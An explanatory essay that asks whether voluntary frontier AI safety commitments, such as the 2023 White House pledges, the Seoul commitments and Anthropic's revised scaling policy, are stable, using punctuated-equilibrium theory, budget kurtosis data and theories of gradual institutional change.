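# Are voluntary frontier AI safety commitments stable? The evidence from punctuated-equilibrium research

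## What the commitments are and what stability would mean

Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments are public promises in which the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) set out how they will test, secure and release their models. No law compelled the companies to make these promises, and no regulator enforces them. Since 2023, the United States, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters, has relied mainly on them for AI safety policy. Whether that can continue depends partly on the companies and partly on how policy changes, which political scientists have studied for decades. According to the theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy on a given subject barely moves for years and then changes in rare, large bursts. If the theory fits AI, a long period without change is weak evidence that the promises will survive the next shock.

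Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions, while older AI programs usually did one. The companies that signed a pledge at a 2024 summit in Seoul defined the term as covering highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That definition is relative, so a model can stop meeting it without changing, perhaps within months of release. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes developers recouping much of an enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and the model becomes "sub-frontier". Few companies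 can afford to compete on those terms. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI, Mistral in France and Zhipu AI in China also build large models.

A voluntary commitment is a published safety promise that no law compels a company to make and no regulator enforces. Self-governance is the wider arrangement in which companies write, interpret and enforce their own safety rules. A company that breaks a commitment may still damage its reputation or even be held liable in court. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a promise that most of an industry keeps can become a legal standard of care. Courts would apply that standard only after harm has occurred and somebody has sued.

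### Three kinds of promise

Companies have made promises to governments, written their own safety policies, and entered agreements with one another. These commitments differ in whom they are made to and who can change them.

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House, among other things, to have insiders and outside experts test their systems before release (fact sheet in AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework for severe risks. A government can publicise such promises and hold legislation in reserve. The Biden administration, for example, announced the 2023 pledges together with a plan for an executive order and a bipartisan law.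 A government can also lose interest, for instance after an election.

A company writes, approves and revises its safety policy alone. The policy usually names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards that must then be in place. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called promises of this form "if-then commitments". He argued, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), that people who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve had set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had set them for halting its development.

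In an agreement among companies, each signatory benefits more from restraint if the others also hold back. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. It is a four-point plan of independent audits and internal controls, with no announced means of enforcement.

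The categories overlap. President Trump also signed the Joint Commitment, and in his remarks in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he treats it as a company pact that he joined as president. In the Seoul pledge, companies promised governments that they would write their own policies. The distinction still matters for stability because a company can rewrite its own policy at any time, whereas a joint text stays the same even if a signatory ignores it.

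### Wording, conduct and who decides

Stability can refer to the text of a commitment, compliance with it, or the arrangement that leaves safety to companies. Each can change without the others, and much of the disagreement about whether self-governance is "working" comes from people looking at different ones.

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows that the text of a commitment can change while the arrangement behind it stays the same. In the original version of September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it released a rewritten version, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a way to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. Firstpost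 reported that the pause clause was gone, and that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The wording of a central promise changed a great deal, but the arrangement was the same because Anthropic both wrote and removed the clause by itself. A study of compliance would have missed the removal, because withdrawing a promise does not count as breaking it.

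The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Readers can compare the versions line by line, but they can't infer much from the count alone, because a revision can tighten a rule as easily as loosen it.

With the Seoul pledge it was compliance that slipped while the text stood still. The signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories with no framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI; IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. (Compliance with the White House pledges is a separate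 matter, and the subject of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).)

The arrangement can also change while the text stays the same. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company still chooses most of the wording. A developer covered by the law could leave its existing policy unchanged, but breaking that policy would now mean breaking state law.

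### The outcomes and their signs

Discussions of what comes next usually consider whether the commitments will persist, erode gradually, or collapse abruptly after some triggering event. They leave out a fourth possibility, that law takes over piece by piece without any dramatic moment. The table below splits "collapse" in two because the word covers two very different events.

| Outcome | Who decides on safety | What an observer would see |
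|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The companies | Revisions are modest and go in both directions; companies deliver the tests and reports they promised; attempts to regulate frontier models fail or stay marginal |
| Gradual erosion | The companies | Thresholds grow vaguer, deadlines slip and exceptions multiply, with no single step large enough to draw much notice |
| Gradual replacement by law | Legislatures, regulators and courts, a piece at a time | One jurisdiction after another turns a promised practice into a duty with penalties |
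| Abrupt collapse into binding law | A government, within months | Mandatory testing or licensing passes soon after a shock, on terms that legislators had recently refused |
| Abrupt collapse into no promises | The companies, without stated limits | Several leading developers drop or openly ignore their central promises within months of one another |

The line between gradual and abrupt change is a matter of judgement. Political scientists reserve the word "punctuation" for a policy change far larger than the usual yearly adjustments. It is reasonable to apply the same test here and call a change a collapse only if it is both fast and large. A single government order is harder to classify. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive against one Anthropic model, Fable 5. Such an order overrides a company's decision about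 one product, and it counts towards a collapse only if it becomes a general power over later models.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, describe how a collapse towards law might happen. A damaging and highly visible crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the actors who would normally block them, so resistance to binding rules gives way. They are writing about agreements between states, which are harder to reach than a domestic law. They argue that this could happen if governments prepare for it, but do not predict that it will. In the United States, the resulting law might resemble Third Way's proposal, which would bar the sale of a frontier model that failed a mandatory review.

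The opposite collapse would start with a defection. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each gains by cheating. If all developers keep strong safety practices, they share lower risks and more public trust. A developer that drops those practices while the rest keep them moves faster and spends less, which puts pressure on the others to follow. Anthropic cited competition and the absence of regulation when it removed its pause clause, and a whole industry would cite the same reasons in such a cascade. For now, though, the episode fits erosion better, because it involves one company revising one clause.

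Erosion and replacement are the easiest outcomes to confuse because both are slow and they can happen at once. GovAI observes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. A company might therefore soften its policy in the same year a state makes the policy compulsory. Whether that leaves the public better protected depends on which part the company softened and which the law covers.

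A commitment can weaken while its wording stays the same, and an observer who checked only the wording would record it as stable. Political scientists use the term "drift" for cases where a rule stays the same while the circumstances it governs change. For example, a company might keep its testing rule word for word while its models become far more capable. Testing that was thorough for a chatbot may be inadequate for a system that acts on its own for hours.

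### What each side has at stake

Supporters of self-governance first cite speed. Hyperdimensional argues that a government safety standard could be irrelevant within months of publication, and that every week of delay shortens the already brief period in which a developer earns back its costs. The point about delay concerns the companies' finances and has no direct bearing on safety. Supporters also cite expertise, since the people who understand the models best mostly work for the companies that built them. Trump made a rough version of this point after the September meeting. According to Duball, he told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models".

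Flexibility is perhaps the strongest argument for voluntary commitments. Legislators who write rules for harms that nobody has yet studied will get some of them wrong, and bad rules are hard to remove. Wildeford cites as a warning the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that environmentalists want. Voluntary commitments let companies find out what works before legislators write rules. Airlines adopted safety standards through their trade associations before those standards became the basis of federal regulation, and on this view AI companies are at the same early stage.

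Critics answer that the companies judge their own conduct. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses AI governance on six criteria and rates the voluntary commitments as failing on four and strained on the other two: developers define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results, and no institution can compel them to delay or withdraw a model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reviews work by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who warned that the expense of a pause gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler treats legitimacy as the deeper objection, asking whether the people who hold the power should also write its rules. He returned to this objection after the Joint Commitment in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*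 (2026), writing that the companies remained free to define the scope of their own oversight.

The argument from speed can also count against self-governance. The aviation industry had decades to turn custom into regulation, and it could learn from crashes. Wildeford, who generally favours voluntary commitments as a first step, notes that the Austin Dam collapse of 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. An AI failure might be too large to learn from in this way.

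By 2026 few prominent participants were defending pure self-governance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, made Google's case for an industry-backed body under federal oversight that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. Cato Institute (2026) described a similar arrangement, in which private experts would run the evaluations and a federal agency would make the final decision on whether to block a model, but warned that the history of self-regulation in the securities industry gives reason to doubt that the roles would stay so clearly divided. The current dispute is over who makes the final decision when a company and an outside examiner disagree.

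Durability therefore matters to both camps. If the promises erode, supporters lose the main thing they offered in exchange for freedom from regulation. If law replaces the promises after a disaster, supporters get the hurried statute they feared, and critics get binding rules only after the harm those rules were meant to prevent. The rules also might not be good. Wilkinson and colleagues caution that past crises have often produced some kind of governance, but not reliably good governance, and that much depended on what institutions had prepared beforehand.

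## The theory of long stability and sudden policy change

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated-equilibrium theory to explain why the same legislatures and agencies that usually change policy in small steps occasionally make enormous changes. Existing theories tended to explain one or the other. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they offered a single explanation for both. They borrowed the name from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had argued in 1972 that species usually appear quickly, in geological terms, and then barely change until they die out.

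German citizenship law shows the pattern. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, 2018) recounts how a 1913 law that tied citizenship to descent stayed in place for nearly 87 years, through the Weimar Republic, the Third Reich and the Bonn Republic. Amendments in 1977 and 1990 were small. Then in May 1999 parliament opened citizenship to children born and raised in Germany, whatever their parents' descent.

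### How a subsystem holds an issue and loses it

A president or legislature can attend to only a few of the thousands of issues a modern government faces at any one time. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how governments cope by leaving nearly all of them to policy subsystems, the small sets of officials, interest groups and experts who normally decide an issue. A subsystem becomes a policy monopoly when one interest dominates it and excludes outsiders. A monopoly needs an institutional structure that makes the decisions and a favourable policy image, which is a shared understanding of the issue that combines facts with an emotional tone. The image works best when it is easy to explain and appeals to widely shared values. Nuclear power had an excellent image in the 1950s, when the promise was electricity "too cheap to meter" (Baumgartner and Jones,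 1991, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*).

While the image holds, critics may win minor adjustments, but the subsystem's basic arrangement survives. This is negative feedback, in which pressure for change provokes a response that restores the existing arrangement, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains how insiders maintain the arrangement. They divide a policy into pieces so small that few outsiders have time to follow them. They settle disputes among themselves, because a member who takes a grievance elsewhere brings in more participants and loses influence. They also present the issue as dull, or as too technical for anyone without training.

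This stability is threatened when the policy's image changes. Opponents present different facts or persuade people to feel differently about the old ones, and groups that had ignored the issue begin to care about it. The subsystem is usually closed to these groups, so they look for another venue, which is an institution with authority to decide the issue. A court might hear the case, a different congressional committee might claim it, or a state might act where the federal government has not. American government has so many overlapping venues that a campaign blocked in one often has a chance in another.

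A venue that takes up the issue also lends weight to the critics' view of it. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) compares the result to a snowball. A new image of the issue weakens the old venue's claim to authority over it, and when other institutions claim that authority, they reinforce the new image. This is positive feedback, in which each change makes further change more likely. Eventually the newcomers are strong enough to rewrite the rules. Baumgartner and Jones called this "subsystem collapse" in a 1991 article, though they allowed that there are degrees of it. The newcomers usually create their own institutions, which remain after the public has lost interest and form the basis of a new period of stability.

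Federal crime policy in the United States went through the whole sequence within a few years. Before the late 1960s, the federal government played a modest part in crime policy. Then press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming crime as the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings all rose together, at a time of serious urban unrest. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures stopped moving together and the issue returned to its subsystem. Baumgartner and colleagues say they can't identify which of the three was the primary cause, so any single measure of public attention may be unreliable as an early warning.

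Attention to an issue often doesn't change policy. Baumgartner argues that large change is unlikely while the existing policy seems to work tolerably well, or while there is no widely accepted alternative. The 2007 financial crisis discredited the regulation of mortgages and securities so badly that people with radically different ideas could at least try to get them adopted. Large change doesn't require a dramatic event. Minor events can add up, just as sand falling grain by grain onto a pile eventually causes a landslide. Cairney therefore cautions against equating a punctuation with a single event. An event may only start a process that takes many years to settle.

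### Why institutions ignore warnings and then overreact

The 1993 book explained how subsystems rise and fall, but it didn't give a full account of how people in government make decisions. Jones and Baumgartner set out to supply one in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005). They start from the observation that lobbyists, agencies and research institutes produce far more information than any official can read, so attention is the scarce resource.

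An ideal policymaker would combine many indicators into a weighted average and adjust policy in proportion to it. By the central limit theorem, if there are enough independent indicators and their weights are not too unequal, this average roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, even when the separate indicators do not. Policy changes would then cluster around a typical size, with many moderate changes and very few extreme ones.

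Policymakers focus on one or two indicators and neglect the rest. The neglected ones get worse until nobody can overlook them, and then policymakers rush to catch up. Jones and Baumgartner call this disproportionate information processing, meaning that policymakers respond too little to most signals and too much to a few. One of their examples is the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where officials had plenty of information about problems but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers published photographs of prisoners being abused.

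Jones and Baumgartner illustrated this with a simulation in which they generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, none of them normally distributed, and added them up with equal weights. The total had a kurtosis of 2.94. (Kurtosis measures how far a distribution combines many tiny values with a few extreme ones, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.) When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. The indicators were no more extreme than before, so the increase came from dividing attention less evenly among them. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge that they have no general theorem for this part of the argument, so it rests on simulations and on how well the results match real data.

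### Friction, with a worked example

Even after officials notice a problem, they must get a decision through an institution. Institutional friction is the effort this takes. Legislators, for instance, have to bargain, hold hearings and get past vetoes.

Jones and Baumgartner think that friction weakens as the pressure for change grows. Opponents who easily block a modest reform may be unable to stop a popular one, and some of them join it. Jones and Baumgartner model this by cubing the signal, which shrinks weak signals and magnifies strong ones. A signal of 0.5 produces a response of 0.125, while a signal of 2 produces a response of 8. If friction instead subtracted a fixed amount from every response, policy would react less but still in proportion.

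Friction also lets pressure for change build up. Suppose the gap between a policy and what circumstances call for widens by one unit every month. An institution that acts as soon as the gap reaches one unit makes twelve one-unit changes a year. An institution that waits until the gap reaches six units makes two six-unit changes a year. Both move policy by twelve units a year. But after five months the second has changed nothing and has a gap of five units, so anyone judging it by its record would be most confident in its stability just before it made a large change.

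The date of action is predictable when pressure is steady, but not when it is random. Suppose a coin toss decides each month whether the gap widens by two units or stays the same. The average is still one unit a month, but the second institution now needs three heads before it acts. That takes six months on average, but one time in eight it takes only three, and about one time in eleven the institution has still not acted after nine.

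Pressure can also ease. If heads adds one unit and tails removes one, and the institution acts when the gap reaches six in either direction, the average wait grows from 6 months to 36. For much of that time, pressure rises and falls without changing policy. An observer who sees a scare pass without action can't tell whether the pressure remains.

Jones and Baumgartner ran a fuller version of this model for a million periods. Their simulated institution responded fully to signals above a threshold and partly, or not at all, to those below it. Whatever it left unanswered carried over to the next period, unless a signal in the opposite direction arrived. Without friction, the responses followed the same bell curve as the signals. With any appreciable friction, they always included far more tiny changes and far more huge ones. But even a version with a great deal of friction produced less extreme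 results than the actual record of US budgets. Jones and Baumgartner think this is because the model lacked positive feedback and the mental limits described above.

### Cascades, which need no build-up

In a cascade, which is a form of positive feedback, people copy one another, so each move prompts more moves. Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010), in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, distinguish cascades from friction by whether the participants need each other's consent. Any partner in a coalition government can hold up a decision by withholding consent, while a newspaper editor who sees a rival run a story can follow it the same day. A cascade therefore doesn't require a backlog of neglected problems. It can also prevent change, since people copy inaction as readily as action.

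The two researchers tested the distinction on Belgium in the 1990s. They used 10,555 questions that members of parliament from twelve parties asked the government, and 180,265 items from nine newspapers and television channels, sorted into 25 issues. For each party or outlet and each issue, they measured how unevenly attention changed from one week or day to the next. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, and a normal distribution scores about 0.125.

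They then used regression to remove one mechanism at a time. For friction, they removed whatever they could predict from a party's own earlier attention and the time since its last surge of interest, and for imitation, whatever they could predict from other parties' earlier changes. If a mechanism causes bursts, removing it should leave a smoother series.

| Unevenness of attention | Parliament | News media |
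|---|---|---|
| Original series | 0.757 | 0.606 |
| Friction removed | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| Imitation removed | 0.636 | 0.559 |
| Both removed | 0.446 | 0.443 |

Friction mattered more than imitation in both parliament and the media. With friction already removed, removing imitation lowered the score by only 0.004 in parliament and by 0.020 in the media, where journalists watch each other all day. Both reductions are small, but the difference between them is statistically significant. The remaining scores are still far above 0.125, so something else also causes bursts, perhaps the limits of human attention. Walgrave and Vliegenthart admit that their measures are crude. An outlet that seems to copy another may have heard the same news a day later. The study also concerns attention, which is much easier to change than law.

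The most useful part for AI is their list of conditions that favour cascades: many independent actors, strong competition, quick rewards and penalties, good visibility of what others do, and ease of acting. Frontier AI developers meet most of these conditions. There are only a handful of them, but they compete fiercely, publish their safety policies and can revise them without anyone's permission. Friction matters more in the US Congress, where a bill needs the consent of many people. The two kinds of abrupt collapse would therefore probably work differently. A sudden move to binding law would release pressure that friction had held back, whereas companies suddenly abandoning their promises would be a cascade, which could start without any long build-up for an observer to notice.

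### Who starts it?

Friction and imitation describe what happens to pressure once it exists, but they explain little about who first changes the image of an issue. Beyer and colleagues concede that the literature is still somewhat vague about what shifts national attention.

Baumgartner and Jones describe how policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time, money or reputation in getting a policy adopted, reshape policy images and choose venues. Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, argues that their theory would work just as well without these people. He concludes that it describes how policies change without explaining why, just as Gould and Eldredge described a pattern in the fossil record without proposing a new cause of evolution. Shockley thinks policy entrepreneurs could supply the missing cause by playing the roles that two economists gave to entrepreneurs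 in markets. Joseph Schumpeter's entrepreneurs disrupt an equilibrium by introducing something new, while Israel Kirzner's notice a mismatch and, by exploiting it, bring the market back towards balance.

The 2005 model contains part of an answer. Limited attention and friction are causes, and in simulations they can generate the pattern without any entrepreneurs. Shockley partly accepts this, but objects that these causes determine how much attention an issue gets, not the content of the policy. He also quotes Jones and Baumgartner's admission that "no one simple causal theory can explain policy change across all areas".

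His objection is hard to answer as a point about forecasting. The theory gives a reason to expect bursts of policy change, but it can't be used to predict when the next one will come or whether it will make rules stricter or looser. The direction depends a good deal on who has a proposal ready when the issue gets attention, and on what that proposal contains.

### Change without a burst

Another school of political scientists doubts that bursts of change deserve so much attention. Mahoney and Thelen (2012), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argue that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as abrupt ones. Their opening case is the British House of Lords. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it and had repeated chances, but never did. Governments of different parties cut the chamber's powers in 1911, changed its membership in 1958, and removed most of the hereditary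 peers around the end of the twentieth century. Together, these reforms left the chamber with a different membership and much less power, though none of them replaced it.

Researchers in this school usually distinguish four kinds of gradual change:

- **Drift:** circumstances outgrow an unchanged rule, as when a minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year. The political scientist Jacob Hacker applied the idea to the American welfare state in a 2005 chapter called "Policy Drift", which treats it as a hidden form of retrenchment.
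- **Layering:** new rules go on top of old ones. The life peers of 1958 joined a House of Lords whose hereditary members kept their seats.
- **Conversion:** an institution stays in place while people turn it to a new purpose. The YMCA began with evangelism and became a provider of general services, a change that the sociologists Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton traced in 1963.
- **Displacement:** a new or previously minor arrangement gradually takes over from the dominant one. *Characterising institutional change* (2011) gives the example of market liberalisation in the 1980s, when liberal principles that had long played a subordinate role became the main ones.

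Gradual change in Mahoney and Thelen's sense has a direction, unlike the small random steps of older accounts of policy, and it can transform an institution completely. Two possible outcomes for AI commitments, erosion and piecemeal replacement by law, are gradual changes of this kind. A state law that makes a company follow its own safety policy is a clear case of layering.

### What evidence would separate the two theories

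The most direct test measures how much of the total change came from the largest single step. If one statute accounts for most of it, the evidence supports punctuated-equilibrium theory, whereas ten amendments that each account for about a tenth would support Mahoney and Thelen's theory of gradual change.

A second test is whether attention surges before or during a large change. Baumgartner and Jones expect it to, with new participants and new venues. Drift, by contrast, goes furthest when nobody is paying attention. An important change while press coverage and hearings were flat would therefore count against punctuated-equilibrium theory.

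Both tests can miss drift, because most datasets record decisions and drift happens without one. To detect it, researchers have to measure a rule's effects as well as its text.

Whether researchers find a punctuation can depend on the measure and period they choose, as a dispute over tobacco policy shows. In 1998, 46 American states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the tobacco industry. Shockley reviews three studies of the agreement, published together in 2006. David Givel examined state policies from 1990 to 2003, found that the main results still favoured the industry, and concluded that no real punctuation had occurred. Robert Wood examined the attention and new regulation the agreement brought, and concluded that one had. Jeffrey Worsham studied the period from 1945 to 2004 and found a policy monopoly that had been under strain since the Surgeon General's 1964 report and ended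 in the burst of change in 1998. Worsham's account is compatible with both theories, because more than thirty years of erosion preceded the sudden change.

It may be common for gradual change to discredit an arrangement or build up an alternative to it before a sudden burst completes the change. The gradual and sudden accounts compete only when they describe the same period, so anyone making a claim about AI commitments has to specify the period it covers.

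### Does the theory fit promises by private companies?

Baumgartner and Jones built their theory to explain public policy. An obvious objection to applying it here is that companies make voluntary commitments, so there is no government policy that could be stable or unstable.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a government that could regulate and chooses not to has made a policy. The US government has done so publicly. It announced the companies' pledges in 2023, and in 2026 the president signed the Joint Commitment alongside the companies. The arrangement also has a recognisable image, in which AI moves too fast for legislators and only the companies understand it. This is very close to the technical image that Cairney says insiders use to keep outsiders away.

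The arrangement lacks the other half of a monopoly, a solid institutional structure. No statute gives the companies their role, and no agency's budget depends on the arrangement, so few officials would lose anything if it ended. Public debate about AI also looks more like what Cairney calls an issue network, in which many participants come and go and no group controls the discussion. But he notes that a small, closed group can survive inside an open network. Thousands of people argue about AI policy, while the decision to release a model still rests mostly with a few executives and sometimes a few officials. On balance, "leave it to the companies" counts as a policy with its own subsystem, but one with little institutional protection.

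Because the arrangement has weak foundations, the executive branch can easily interfere with it, as it did in June 2026 with an export control directive against a single Anthropic model. Replacing the arrangement with a general law would meet more friction, because it would require Congress, where a bill can be delayed at many points. Under the theory, one would therefore expect frequent small interventions by the executive and long inaction by Congress, followed by a large statute if pressure for one ever overcomes that friction.

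Epp (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibria in the Private Sector and the Stability of Market Systems*, studied spending by more than 1,200 private firms and found it about as punctuated as public budgets, so friction evidently isn't limited to government. Epp attributes the pattern to deliberation, in which a group has to agree on what to do. The bursts were much smaller where a market set the outcome through many independent decisions. Executives and boards set safety policies by deliberation, so on this evidence we would expect long periods of stability and occasional large revisions.

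Epp studied budgets, though, and a promise is easier to change because rewriting it doesn't require closing a laboratory or dismissing staff. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its safety policy suggest a low threshold for change, although dropping the promise to pause was not a small step. One company's record is not enough to show whether the theory fits.

The more serious difficulty is that the commitments are so recent. The White House pledges date from July 2023, little more than forty months ago, while Germany's old citizenship law lasted about 25 times as long. Baumgartner argues that punctuated change may be "scale-free", meaning that one process produces it at every level. He found similar patterns in the whole federal budget from 1791 to 2010, in its 17 main categories since 1947, and in about 60 smaller ones. This gives some reassurance about applying the theory to a narrow subject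 such as frontier AI, but not to a recent one, because even his narrowest series cover six decades.

AI companies have gone through several generations of models since 2023, so forty months in AI might correspond to decades in a slower industry. This is plausible for the companies, which revise their policies as their models change, but much less plausible for Congress, whose procedures haven't become any faster.

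In the coin-toss example, when pressure could fall as well as rise, the second institution waited 36 months on average, and nearly a third of its waits would last longer than forty. A wait that long is therefore little evidence that an institution is unusually stable. The units are invented, so these figures are not estimates for AI, but a real institution with a high threshold could also go that long without a change.

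In a passage that Shockley quotes, Gould held that a punctuation must be defined relative to the length of the stable period that follows it. By that standard, nobody can yet say whether the 2023 pledges began an equilibrium. Historians will probably treat 2023 as the burst that created the arrangement if it is still in place in 2045, but if Congress passes a comprehensive law in 2027, the pledges will look like the first stage of a four-year change.

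## What budget and agenda datasets show

In August 1950 President Truman signed amendments to Social Security, the American public pension system, that raised old-age and survivors' benefits by 77%. Real spending on the programme had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year. It grew by 25% in the next year and 37% in the one after. Between 1939 and 1950 Congress had made only two very minor adjustments, although two presidents urged reform, committees in both chambers held hearings, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) opens with this case because it fits the pattern that punctuated-equilibrium theory predicts.

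Almost any theory has a case that fits it. A harder test of punctuated-equilibrium theory is to record every change across every subject a government deals with, and see whether the changes as a whole show long periods of stability interrupted by rare, large shifts.

### What researchers count

Baumgartner and Jones collected the original data of the Policy Agendas Project, which sorts the activities of American government by subject from the mid-1940s on. Its coders assign each congressional hearing, statute and executive order to one of 19 major topics, such as health. They do the same for stories in the New York Times and in the Congressional Quarterly Almanac, a yearly record of what Congress did. The project also tracks the spending authority that Congress grants in about 60 consistently defined categories, starting in fiscal year 1947. The Comparative Agendas Project extends this coding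 to other countries. The Danish version has 24 topics and covers parliament from 1953.

Jones and colleagues used 17,041 statutes, 3,659 executive orders, 34,149 newspaper stories and about 66,000 hearings, mostly from 1946 to the late 1990s.

Researchers measure change in two ways. The first is the percentage change in the number of hearings on a topic from one year to the next. If Congress held 24 hearings on health in 1946 and 12 in 1947, the change is −50%. The second is the percentage change in the topic's share of all hearings, so a rise from 10% to 12% is a change of +20%. The two methods differ when government as a whole grows. If Congress doubled its hearings on every topic, the first method would give +100% for each topic and the second would give 0%.

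Fifty years of data on one topic give only fifty annual changes, too few to learn much about rare events. Researchers therefore pool the changes from all topics and years into a single distribution. Nineteen topics over fifty years, for example, give 950 changes.

The statute series counts laws without weighting them by importance, so a sweeping law on frontier models would add one to the count for a broad topic, the same as a small technical amendment. Only the budget series directly measure the size of a government's decisions.

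### Kurtosis, worked through

Researchers usually summarise the pooled changes with kurtosis, the measure that Jones and Baumgartner applied to their simulations. For *n* changes *x* with mean *μ*, the formula is:

kurtosis = [Σ(*x* − *μ*)⁴ ÷ *n*] ÷ [Σ(*x* − *μ*)² ÷ *n*]²

In a hypothetical set of twenty yearly changes, nine are +1%, nine are −1%, one is +10% and one is −10%. Their mean is zero. Their squares add up to 18 + 200 = 218, an average of 10.9. Their fourth powers add up to 18 + 20,000 = 20,018, an average of 1,000.9. Dividing 1,000.9 by the square of 10.9 gives about 8.4. The same ratio is 3 for any normal distribution.

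The two large changes account for 99.9% of the fourth-power total, so the score depends almost entirely on them. The number of observations also limits the score. A series of twenty changes cannot score above about 18, however extreme the changes are, while a series of thousands can score in the hundreds.

L-kurtosis is a steadier measure of the same property. For four changes drawn at random, the calculation takes the gap between the largest and the smallest and subtracts three times the gap between the middle two. L-kurtosis is the average of this result over all possible draws, divided by twice the average gap between two changes drawn at random. One extreme year distorts it less because the calculation doesn't raise anything to the fourth power. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.123, and no distribution can reach 1. The twenty changes above have an L-kurtosis of about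 0.51.

The double exponential distribution shows what heavy tails mean in practice. It has a sharp peak and falls by the same proportion with each equal step away from it. The chance of a change more than *k* standard deviations from the mean is *e* to the power −*k*√2. For four standard deviations, that is 0.0035, or about one change in 286. Under a normal distribution it is about one in 15,800, so the double exponential makes such a change about 55 times more likely. At two standard deviations the ratio is only 1.3, so someone who saw only ordinary years could hardly tell the two distributions apart.

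Suppose 19 equally volatile topics each change once a year. Under the double exponential distribution, a four-standard-deviation change would occur somewhere in government about every 15 years, compared with about every 830 years under the normal distribution. For any one topic named in advance, the average wait under the double exponential would be 286 years. Heavy tails therefore make large changes routine across government as a whole, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one will happen in AI.

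### The American record

Jones and colleagues expected heavier tails where decisions were harder to reach, because of the friction described in the previous section. They put their series in three groups. The first, "inputs", covered elections, general news coverage and the stock market, where changing course needs little agreement. The second, the policy process, covered hearings, specialist coverage of Congress, executive orders and statutes. The third was budgets. Six years later, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues recalculated most of the series over slightly different years and added L-kurtosis in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009).

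| Series | Kurtosis, Jones and colleagues | Kurtosis, Baumgartner and colleagues | L-kurtosis, Baumgartner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget authority, by category | 85.29 | 66.47 | 0.48 |
| Total federal outlays since 1800 | 59.55 | 56.04 | 0.54 |
| House hearings | 29.28 | 26.89 | 0.33 |
| Senate hearings | 28.42 | 34.21 | 0.27 |
| Statutes | 23.81 | 21.02 | 0.25 |
| Congressional Quarterly stories | 23.54 | 28.03 | 0.29 |
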